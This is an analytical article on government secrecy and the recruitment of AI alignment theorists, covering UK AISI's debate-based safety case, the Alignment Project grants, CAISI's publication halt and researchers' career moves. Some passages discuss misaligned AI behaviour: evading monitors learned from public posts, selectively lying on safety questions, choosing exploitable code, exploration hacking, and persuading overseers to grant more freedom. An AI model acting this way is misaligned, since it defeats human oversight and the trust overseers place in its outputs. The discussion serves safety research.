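| Pause in AI-powered cryptography research at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | In effect at the NSA's request, according to the two sources |
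| Keeping methods and exact discovery dates secret | Adopted by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption | Both companies are adding safeguards; the NSA is considering rules |
| US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry | Under consideration |
| A first look for the NSA at significant code-breaking results | Under consideration |

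Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. VandeHei was less certain about the pause and thought it unclear whether every company had complied. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Such a team would be very similar to a secret government theory team, except that its members would work for companies.

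Governments often require clearances for private employees on sensitive government contracts, but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The presidential order on classification does not cover research that companies do for themselves, so the legal basis for a compulsory rule is uncertain. The NSA may not need such a rule, because the companies reportedly stopped when it asked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Theorists at a private company could therefore lose the freedom to publish before any law changed, so the company is a less secure alternative to a government post than it may appear.

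The proposal is also a concrete example of premise 4, that the rules would bar many key researchers. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important research to American staff. One of the sources told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, according to Geo News, that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. GCHQ's lead of several years on public-key encryption would be hard to repeat if so many well-equipped groups can work on the same problem.

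Anthropic and OpenAI also defend research on weaknesses, arguing that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They have told the public that the weaknesses exist but withheld the methods, so that users can protect themselves without getting instructions for an attack. A government alignment team could publish some results this way, such as a warning that a certain kind of monitor fails, but not an argument that a definition of honesty is confused, because readers cannot judge that claim without seeing the argument.

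### Adversaries and tests of success

An adversary who learns that someone can read their code will change it, which is why Ellis thought cryptography most valuable when adversaries know least about it. An alignment theorist, by contrast, usually loses little when a rival developer learns a result. In some alignment work, however, the adversary is the model itself. Public posts about how its monitors work could help it evade them, especially if developers train it on those posts. Most work on what it means for an agent to have goals or to be honest contains nothing a model could exploit in this way.

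Code-breakers also know when they have succeeded, because the intercepted message turns into readable text. A small secret team can check this as well as a large public group can. A code's design is harder to check. Any colleague could confirm in minutes that Cocks's method returned the original message, but Williamson could not confirm that no interceptor would ever find a shortcut. Agencies such as the NSA partly make up for this by employing skilled code-breakers who can attack the agency's own designs, as the IBM team did with DES.

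An alignment theorist who proposes a safe design is in Williamson's position, because they are claiming that no future system will find a way around it. A secret project could hire people to attack its theorists' proposals, and they would catch many errors. But the attackers and theorists would first have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. An attack on a cipher succeeds if it reads the message without the key. If the proposal is a definition of honesty, a critic may offer as a counterexample an AI that misleads people by telling the literal truth, and the theorist may answer that the definition was never meant to cover such cases.

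Ellis's problem was also unusually well posed. He had proved that a solution existed and could say exactly what it had to do, so Patterson could explain it in an afternoon to Cocks, a new employee, who needed no further discussion of what it meant. Conceptual alignment researchers still disagree about their basic terms, and much of what they write to each other is an attempt to state a problem clearly enough for someone like Cocks to solve it.

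## What government AI safety institutes have published

Britain already has a government theory team, the Alignment Team at AISI, which posted its research agenda on the Alignment Forum in May 2025 and answered readers' objections there. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tests AI models and published the results until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop. The two bodies are a direct test of premise 1, that secrecy rules would cover a government theory team, and premise 2, that those rules would keep its members out of public discussion.

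### The Alignment Team's agenda

The UK AISI team writes safety case sketches, which outline how a developer could show that a system is aligned, and treats the gaps in each sketch as research problems. In a post about the agenda, the team explains that many of these problems belong to established fields such as complexity theory, and that it wants to fund specialists in those fields who do not yet work on alignment. It thinks there are already enough problems for about ten times as many theorists as the field has now.

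The first sketches are about honesty, because people could ask an honest AI whether a plan would cause harm. The team hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a system will have some property if its training has enough of everything it needs, such as good human judgments, time and computing capacity. Researchers then need experiments to find out whether real training has enough of these.

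Even a proven guarantee would leave a problem, because the success rate guaranteed by learning theory is usually slightly below 100 percent. Suppose an AI is honest 99.9 percent of the time and answers 10,000 questions. About ten answers will be dishonest. If they occur at random, most will probably concern something trivial, but a capable AI might save all ten for questions about its own safety. As one remedy, the team suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer matters much.

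The post also lists problems the team had not solved. One is "unexploitable search". If someone asks an AI for a computer program, many programs will meet the request, and a misaligned AI could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. The team wanted a way to choose among valid answers without letting the AI steer the choice. Another is how to define honesty formally. Debate rewards correct answers, but an AI can be honest and wrong, and a good definition might let debate work under weaker assumptions.

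The team admitted that many of its problems were not yet precise enough to work on, and it discussed a proof it had not published. According to the isolation objection, a government theorist could not share work at this stage. Pfau (2025), a team member, had described the approach to outsiders in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, dated April 23, two weeks before the agenda appeared.

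### What readers objected to

UK AISI's sequence on debate has six posts. By about October 2025, they had 52 comments, including the team's replies. Of these, 46 were on three posts: those on the prover-estimator protocol (17), the safety case sketch (15) and unexploitable search (14).

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists government email addresses for its four authors, so they published it as part of their government jobs. It also lists outside institutions for two of them, New York University and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

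*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on "good human input", the assumption that human judges reliably reward correct answers. A commenter worried that debate might push the judges into questions unlike any they had considered before. People can handle such questions by doing philosophy, but slowly and with many mistakes, and an AI might exploit their confusion.

Geoffrey Irving broadly agreed and suggested two responses. A debate protocol could report uncertainty when its questions became too different from those people usually judge well. Researchers could also formalise part of a subject as code or proofs, so that fewer answers depended on human judgment.

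The reader doubted that formalising would work. To formalise a subject, researchers need to get the philosophy right, and they have often found flaws in formal theories that at first looked correct. The reader's main example was decision theory, the study of rational choice.

Irving answered by comparing people's theories to Newtonian physics, which works well in ordinary conditions but fails at extreme speeds. Physicists could know where they had tested Newton's theory without knowing what would replace it. An AI could similarly decline to answer questions that went beyond the tested range of people's theories. Irving acknowledged that this would limit how much people could get from the AI, which could be fatal if they had to compete with someone who had a perfect theory. The reader replied that decision theory was far more confused than the comparison implied, and offered to talk.

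Irving, a government scientist, argued for several rounds with a member of the public about the philosophical basis of an official paper, though they did not reach agreement. Both apologised for slow replies. Irving had been ill, which could have delayed him in any job.

Another reader doubted that the proposed safeguards would stop an AI from persuading its human overseers to give it more freedom. A member of the team agreed that this was the weakest part of the sketch and said the team had spent less time on it. If an official had vetted every comment, they might well have objected to that admission.

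Some of the strongest criticism came from a reader who had first raised it on a call with the researchers and then wrote it up so that others could see it. The reader argued that the sketch left most of the alignment problem unsolved because it relied on preventing exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Preventing this completely might be almost as hard as alignment itself. As with the 2025 debate protocol, a closed team with a few well-chosen contacts would have heard this objection, but other researchers would not have.

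Staff who are allowed to post may also get little response. Benjamin Hilton, who leads the team, posted at least five pieces about its grant programme in the summer of 2025, and none had received a comment after about a month.

Premise 2 was false for this team in 2025. Its members could clearly publish unfinished work and admit mistakes in public, though the Forum's record cannot show whether they ever dropped an idea because they expected a manager to object.

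### What AISI keeps secret

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says the institute's work is too sensitive to publish the "full scope" of its methods and research objectives. The agenda omits details of the work on dual-use science, which concerns scientific abilities that people could misuse. The section on alignment has no such omission, and in it the institute promised to publish a safety case sketch about debate, which it did soon afterwards.

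The theorists therefore work openly within a partly closed institute. Their colleagues work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and share findings with the US government and national security partners. A theorist at AISI could in principle learn something from them in casual conversation that would make a later post awkward to publish.

This seldom seems to involve classified results, because the baseline check AISI required for most posts in 2025 is not meant for regular access to Secret material. Companies' confidential information is probably a more common constraint.

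AISI has avoided the worst form of the isolation problem by keeping most of its theorists' work separate from its secrets. This separation hinders the theorists if the secret tests contain something they need, since their agenda includes experiments on whether debate works with real models.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays theorists who do not work for it. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The original backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Another backer was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder that runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical assurances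 for AI systems.

OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of the first round:

| Stage or sum | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Proposals shortlisted | 101 |
| Projects funded | 60 |
| Total funding | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |

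The successful projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

In its call for proposals on the Alignment Forum, The Alignment Project arranged its questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and concentrated on areas it thought the field underrated. The winners included the economists Dirk Bergemann, at Yale, and Stephen Morris, at MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour and will apply this to AI. For example, an engineer can design an AI to forget things, which might make it easier to control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, so that developers can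 better predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

### Grants instead of government posts

A grant removes most of the obstacles to recruitment. Bergemann can stay at Yale, keep a professor's salary and work on alignment without a security clearance. The government also gets 60 groups trying different approaches, and the experiments on sparse networks suggest this variety is useful when nobody has a working solution.

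Academic grantees normally expect to publish. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the money, computing and expert support on offer but gives no publication terms, so each grantee's freedom to publish depends on the grant agreement. A clause letting the funder delay publication would do the most harm if it covered blog posts and comments as well as papers.

Grants suit well-defined problems best. Once the Alignment Team has turned a gap in a safety case into a precise question about learning theory, a specialist at any university can work on it, much as Clifford Cocks could work on James Ellis's problem at GCHQ. But someone first has to decide which questions matter and how the answers would fit together, and at AISI a few employees do much of this more conceptual work. The government would still need a theory team, although a much smaller one than if it did all the research itself.

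The employees are also the grantees' link to what the government knows. AISI offers each project an alignment researcher to "bounce ideas off". If that researcher had read secret results showing that a grantee's main assumption was false, they could perhaps suggest another approach but could not explain why.

A theorist who leaves a permanent job for a grant could be looking for work again when it ends. In February 2026, AISI expected to open a second round of grants that summer. It now says on the project's page that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round seems to have used all £27 million.

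Grants could also compromise researchers' independence. AI companies supplied part of the money, with OpenAI giving about a fifth, and a grantee who hopes for more funding may hesitate to publish an argument that a funder's main safety method cannot work. A government employee faces similar pressure from a minister, so the choice between a grant and a government post depends partly on whether the theorist's work is more likely to displease a company or a minister. The field is also small enough that the same people hold several roles. For example, Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, sits on the project's advisory board. Outside reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

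### The order to stop publishing in the United States

Until June 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, also looked like an open institute. It posted evaluations of Chinese models. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was the most capable from any Chinese developer but still behind the leading American ones. NIST published a similar evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. CAISI also had agreements to test American companies' models before release. In May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

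President Trump then signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up two things:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** Officials would measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
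- **A voluntary testing framework.** Companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality and non-disclosure.

The order explicitly avoids creating a licensing requirement. It also moves leadership of cyber testing to the security agencies, which only have to consult the Commerce Department and NIST.

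The order is ambiguous about who may see the results. It directs the agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives the NSA director power to make "such a determination". That phrase most naturally refers to the threshold, since the order has just told the agencies to "determine" it, but it could also cover the decision to share. Neither reading guarantees public access to the results.

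On June 9, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Nothing in the order forbids CAISI to publish, so if the report is right, the pause came from an informal instruction.

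Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He took the broader reading of the order, under which the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign theft was a serious risk. But he argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd applied the isolation objection to the public; he was worried about what outsiders would lose, and did not discuss whether CAISI's own work would get worse.

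### What CAISI has published since

The halt was not complete, and within two months of an order that set up classified cyber benchmarks, CAISI was again publishing cyber results, including some about American models. On July 17, it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged this Chinese model about as good at cyber tasks as an American model released in February. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute, followed six days later. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

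In a letter published in August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements and had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In its 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this subject and publish evaluations as appropriate. For Kimi K3, the missing findings may have an innocent explanation, because the way its developer hosted the model limited what the two institutes could test.

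The White House finished the testing framework by August 3 but did not release it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it under freedom-of-information law and sued. The government handed over 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said only "very partly" revealed the framework (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Freedom-of-information requests are too slow for a research discussion, and they depend on outsiders knowing what to ask for.

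By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent head, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. That is not true of the whole period since June, given the two July reports. Some work has also continued to appear through other channels. In October Scale AI published a test of the risks of AI in chemistry, which it had developed through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

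Then on November 24 CAISSI itself released a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until February 22. "SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. The draft explains how to test models but doesn't include results for particular models. A government that wanted to keep its test results secret could likewise publish the general argument in alignment theory and withhold the data.

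### Whether theory would follow

The American restrictions concerned tests of models. Executive Order 14409 covers cyber abilities, and the reported instruction covered model reviews. Neither mentions theory, and officials have little reason to hide theoretical work such as an argument about what honesty means. CAISI's July reports also suggest that the government will release fairly sensitive results when it sees an advantage, for example to warn about a Chinese model.

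However, UK AISI's record suggests that the subject alone doesn't explain the secrecy. In spring 2026, UK AISI published its evaluation of the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5, an American model, and reported that it was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July, it published cyber results for two Chinese models and announced plans to test a third. The two institutes do similar tests and sometimes work together, but their governments disagreed about who should see the results.

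Rules meant for other researchers could also restrict theorists. If a ministry tells an institute to pause its test reports, a manager may apply this to every post with the institute's name on it, including a proof about a hypothetical agent. Theory that depends on experiments is even more vulnerable to such restrictions. If officials added tests of controllability to the classified benchmarks, AISI's kind of safety case would lose much of its public evidence, even if every theorem remained public.

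The speed of the change matters for recruitment. A theorist who joined CAISI on May 1, 2026, impressed by its public reports, would have been there only 39 days, and still learning the job, when the reported halt began. The halt would have lasted at least 38 days, until the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared, and in June the theorist would not have known how long it would continue.

Britain could make the same change, since civil service rules already require AISI's staff to get permission to publish. The Alignment Team's openness therefore depends on managers and ministers continuing to allow it. A theorist considering a post there could ask for written standing permission to publish, or keep a university position, as Pfau did. Neither would prevent a determined minister from restricting publication, but either would make it easier for the theorist to leave.

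The Alignment Project's grantees are better protected than AISI's staff from government restrictions on publication. An instruction to AISI's staff would not apply to a grantee such as an economist at Yale, unless the grant agreement gave the funder control over publication. The government could stop funding the project's 60 groups in eight countries, but it could not stop them from talking to each other.

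## Which researchers have accepted government posts

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Irving and Christiano later took government posts, Irving at AISI and Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Amodei runs Anthropic. Another alignment researcher, Collin Burns, accepted the top job at CAISI in April 2026, but the government reversed its decision within days.

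So premise 5, that many eligible theorists would decline, can't mean that the best-known ones always decline. But none of these three jobs was on a secret theory team, so the jobs are better evidence about government work in general than about work under secrecy.

### Why Irving joined AISI

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023, started in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist.

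In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for the move. He thought that safety research, including theory, was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help developers coordinate. He also expected to have more influence at AISI than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favoured AISI. The move was also a personal relief, because safety work at a company can speed up AI as well as make it safer. Irving had found this uncomfortable, although he thought the benefits often outweighed the risks.

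Irving later added a reason that counts against premise 5. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he listed access to national security officials, who work in secret, as one of the main advantages of working at AISI, because some of the information needed to understand AI risks comes from them. Another advantage was that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI presented its own research together with work by outside evaluators such as METR, foreign officials listened more closely than they would have to the evaluators alone.

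Irving had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of the research he wanted to do needed a company's models and computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called this view "a bad take", because he had found much more scope for independent research than he expected.

Irving's own time did shift away from alignment research, however. At first, about 80 percent of his technical advising concerned safety cases. By the end, only about 20 percent concerned alignment, and he spread the rest across most of AISI's research teams. He enjoyed the variety, but a theorist who wanted to work only on proofs might not.

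Irving also found that AISI had less bureaucracy than DeepMind when he arrived, and only a little more as it grew. He thought good results had persuaded officials to give AISI more freedom. He was trying to recruit experienced researchers when he made these comments, so he had a reason to emphasise the good parts. But he had also worked at both an AI company and a government institute, which few people in the field have done.

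### Why he left

Irving left AISI in 2026 because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He thinks he can do his work only in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. He described AISI as his favourite job so far and planned to stay on as an adviser, so his departure is not evidence that secrecy or pay leads theorists to leave government.

Location can strongly affect whether a theorist accepts a government post. Harris and Harris want to move sensitive research to guarded sites far from cities. A theorist whose partner works in London or San Francisco might refuse such a post even if the salary and publication rules were acceptable. Hiring would be easier for an office in Berkeley, but it would be harder to guard than a remote site.

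Several colleagues moved with Irving to a new non-profit, Resolution. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's Alignment Team, and others from the team have joined. The other founders come from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had earlier left a tenured university post to work on alignment.

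AISI had recruited these theorists but could not keep them. Irving's family reasons explain only his own departure. In its launch post on the Alignment Forum, Resolution gives mainly scientific reasons for creating a large new organisation:

- **Several approaches at once.** The founders don't expect any one line of research to succeed, so they want to pursue many and use partial results from one to fill gaps in another. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months, they may get few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives.
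- **Automation.** They want AI agents to do much of the mathematics and run experiments, which requires engineers and a great deal of computing.
- **Money and security.** One large organisation can raise funds more easily than several small ones and spread the cost of security across all its research.

Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if the early work went well. The American centre has $10 million a year, and ABC News puts the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, at roughly $80 million. Resolution's initial target was larger than AISI's annual budget, though the money might have to last several years.

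This suggests that limited scope for research may be a bigger obstacle to keeping theorists than pay or secrecy. A government can expand that scope more easily than it can change where a researcher's partner lives, because it can afford a large theory group if ministers want one.

Resolution's founders also considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they might find only reasons to think alignment is very hard, and they thought it would be easier to be "loud from the outside". A civil servant who needs permission to publish has a similar problem. But Irving and his colleagues publicly criticised their own methods while at AISI, so saying they left to speak more freely would be a guess.

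The founders will not escape secrecy altogether either. They plan to publish quickly and openly by default, but will first review work that people could misuse. They also expect developers to withhold some of the strongest models from the public for long periods. Developers may share these models only with organisations that have good security, and may not be free to decide alone who gets access. A theorist at Resolution who wants to study such a model may have to accept some of the restrictions that come with a government post. But Resolution can choose its own publication rules, except where a company or government sets conditions on access.

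### Senior and junior researchers

Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. This is the most direct evidence for premise 5 from anyone who has recruited for a government institute, although he gave no figures and was talking about AISI in general, not only its theorists.

Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies are making a mistake by staying there. Each tends to think they must continue their research agenda because nobody else is pursuing it. He argues that they should instead think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge that governments badly need. Colleagues would take over some of the work if one of them left. It would probably be bad if they all left at once, but he thinks one more safety researcher is currently worth more to a government or non-profit than to a company.

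The argument is weaker for theorists. Irving himself says that the companies do hardly any theory, so a theorist who leaves may have no colleagues able to take over. If that theorist spent four days a week advising a government on other subjects, research on their approach could slow down badly. The theorist could reasonably refuse the post to keep that research going.

A shortage of senior people would matter more to a theory team than to a team that runs standard tests, because junior theorists need someone to pose problems for them, as James Ellis did for Clifford Cocks at GCHQ.

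Resolution could make this shortage worse, because its founders plan to hire experienced people rather than those who still need a lot of mentoring. They acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for junior researchers and leave fewer experienced people to lead other new organisations. AISI could end up training young theorists who leave once they are ready to lead research. Even so, a government might get several good years of work from each of them, and some might return.

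### Christiano and the US institute

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. In early 2024, news spread that he might join the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the possible appointment. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

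The government appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety despite reported threats by NIST staff to resign, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica found no public sign that anyone at NIST was about to resign, and the Commerce Department does not comment on its staffing. The policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik wrote on X that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that it would be serious if scientists were really threatening to leave.

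The dispute shows that a willing and eligible theorist can still meet resistance from future colleagues. The resistance apparently did not stop Christiano's appointment or drive him out. He stayed after the presidency changed hands in January 2025, when the institute's future was in doubt. Fortune (2025) reported in February that expected layoffs could be fatal to the institute because most of its staff were still on probation. A theorist leaving a permanent university job would have to consider that risk.

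In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government work in the past tense. But the OpenAI Foundation called him a current senior adviser at CAISI and said he would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. Because CAISI mainly evaluates models, he can take little part in its work while he holds both roles.

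#### Whether he lost his public voice

Christiano had been one of the most prominent writers on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. One commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) had the impression that he largely stopped commenting on LessWrong, and in a private chat group for safety researchers, around the time he joined the government. This commenter thought it might be sensible for some people to join powerful institutions, even if they lose their public voice, while others remain independent. Another commenter often wondered what Christiano would think of a new idea and wasn't sure whose posts to read instead.

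These are only readers' impressions, and the first reader admitted they had been away from the private chat group for a long time. Government rules may not be the cause, since anyone who starts a demanding job testing models has less time to answer comments about theory. But the field loses their comments either way. If a theorist of Christiano's standing joined a secret team, other researchers might notice the missing criticism well before any missing papers.

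His statement also shows that a government adviser could still write frankly about AI risk in 2026. He put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Some commenters thought he had softened his tone because he was becoming a director, and another found the post starker than his earlier writing. The statement covered his beliefs and his new role, so it is weak evidence of what he could have published about his work at CAISI.

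Researchers who leave a company cannot always speak freely either. Christiano confirmed, when readers asked, that he had signed the standard version of the agreement OpenAI had required from departing employees. According to a summary one reader cited, the agreement included a lifelong duty not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees and investors. Christiano disagreed with the summary's legal and practical analysis. He also said he had owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST, so he did not have to sell any to take the post.

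### Burns and the directorship of CAISI

Burns had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, as a member of the technical staff at Anthropic. His best-known alignment research is mostly experimental. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI, then replaced him before he had fully joined.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns but said the department had decided to move in a different direction. It also quotes the department's praise for Burns's replacement, Chris Fall. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the government had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal battle with the company.

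The Post's account fits the timing better, since the department gave no other reason for dropping a candidate it had just selected. If the account is right, the appointment ended for political reasons. Burns had accepted, so his case does not support premise 5. It is closer to premise 4, that the rules would bar many key researchers, but no published rule barred him. If officials always rejected people who had worked for Anthropic, they would lose one of the largest groups of alignment researchers in the world. The government does not seem to have avoided the company's products consistently, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using an Anthropic model at the time.

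Other researchers may become less willing to apply after seeing this. A company employee normally has to resign before starting a federal job, and may be left without shares or a salary if the government withdraws the offer a few days later. A non-profit researcher on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would still have an employer to return to. A government that wanted to hire company researchers could complete every political check before asking them to resign.

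Fall, a former Energy Department official who had most recently worked at the research non-profit MITRE, also left quickly, resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. A theorist who accepted a job at CAISI in early April would have seen the department choose Burns, replace him with Fall and then put Raman in charge by the end of the summer. Any informal promise about research time or freedom to publish would have depended on the next director agreeing to it.

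### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The legal battle that apparently cost Burns the job began when Anthropic told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and announced that any organisation doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic, even outside defence contracts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* judged that this wider ban exceeded his department's authority. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reported that a court had temporarily halted the designation.

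OpenAI meanwhile signed an agreement with the Pentagon that seemed to accept some of the terms Anthropic had refused. According to The Information, current and former OpenAI employees voiced concern about it on social media. Altman and Boaz Barak, a technical employee who works on AI safety, tried to reassure staff, as did OpenAI's head of national security partnerships. OpenAI then changed the contract to forbid domestic surveillance using commercially purchased data. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services under the deal.

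The public complaints were about what the government might do with AI, not about clearances or the freedom to publish. So some people who would accept secrecy on a civilian alignment project might refuse to join one run by the Pentagon. A written limit on how the government could use the team's results might do more to recruit them than a higher salary.

Complaining on social media is much easier than resigning, so the reaction doesn't show how many employees would refuse defence work, or what those who said nothing think. It is still relevant to the US-China commission's plan to run an AGI project through company contracts. Under that plan, a theorist who never applied for government work might find that their employer had agreed to it. They would then have to accept the work, ask for another task or leave.

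### Surveys from before the current debate

Two 2019 surveys of AI researchers also found that attitudes depended on the purpose of the work. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals at American companies about working on Defense Department-funded projects. Most were positive or neutral, and more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses. Access to unusual resources and interesting problems attracted respondents, but some disliked how the department might use their work.

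In the other survey, Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021) questioned 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 17 percent of those they contacted. Respondents put the most trust in scientific and international bodies to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. Most opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to military work on logistics.

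Neither survey asked about a secret alignment project, and both predate ChatGPT, the founding of AISI and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Most respondents were not alignment theorists. The results are useful mainly as a warning against treating "government" as one employer. A researcher who distrusts the military might happily work for a science ministry, and one who wants interesting problems might accept a security clearance to work on them.

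### Terms of service at Los Alamos

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs bargained over the terms of secret work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico to become army officers. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, agreed and began preparing to become an officer himself.

Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists Oppenheimer badly wanted to recruit, objected that military discipline would damage the research and that other scientists would refuse to come. In February 1943, Groves and the science administrator James Conant sent Oppenheimer a letter that he could show to recruits. The laboratory would start under civilian management, and the scientists would not become officers before 1944. Bacher joined on the condition that his resignation would take effect the day the laboratory became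 military. The army never carried out the change. Rabi declined to move to Los Alamos but visited as a consultant.

The recruits accepted a remote site, censored letters and severe limits on what they could tell their families, but many of them would not accept a chain of command in which a superior could settle a scientific argument by rank. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow discussion across the laboratory, including a regular meeting for the scientific staff, although Groves preferred to compartmentalize the work.

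Leading alignment theorists might have similar bargaining power, because others would notice whether they joined. They could ask for a civilian employer, a list of topics that need no review and the right to discuss problems across compartments. They could also adapt Bacher's condition by accepting a post on the written understanding that they would leave if the government classified abstract work.

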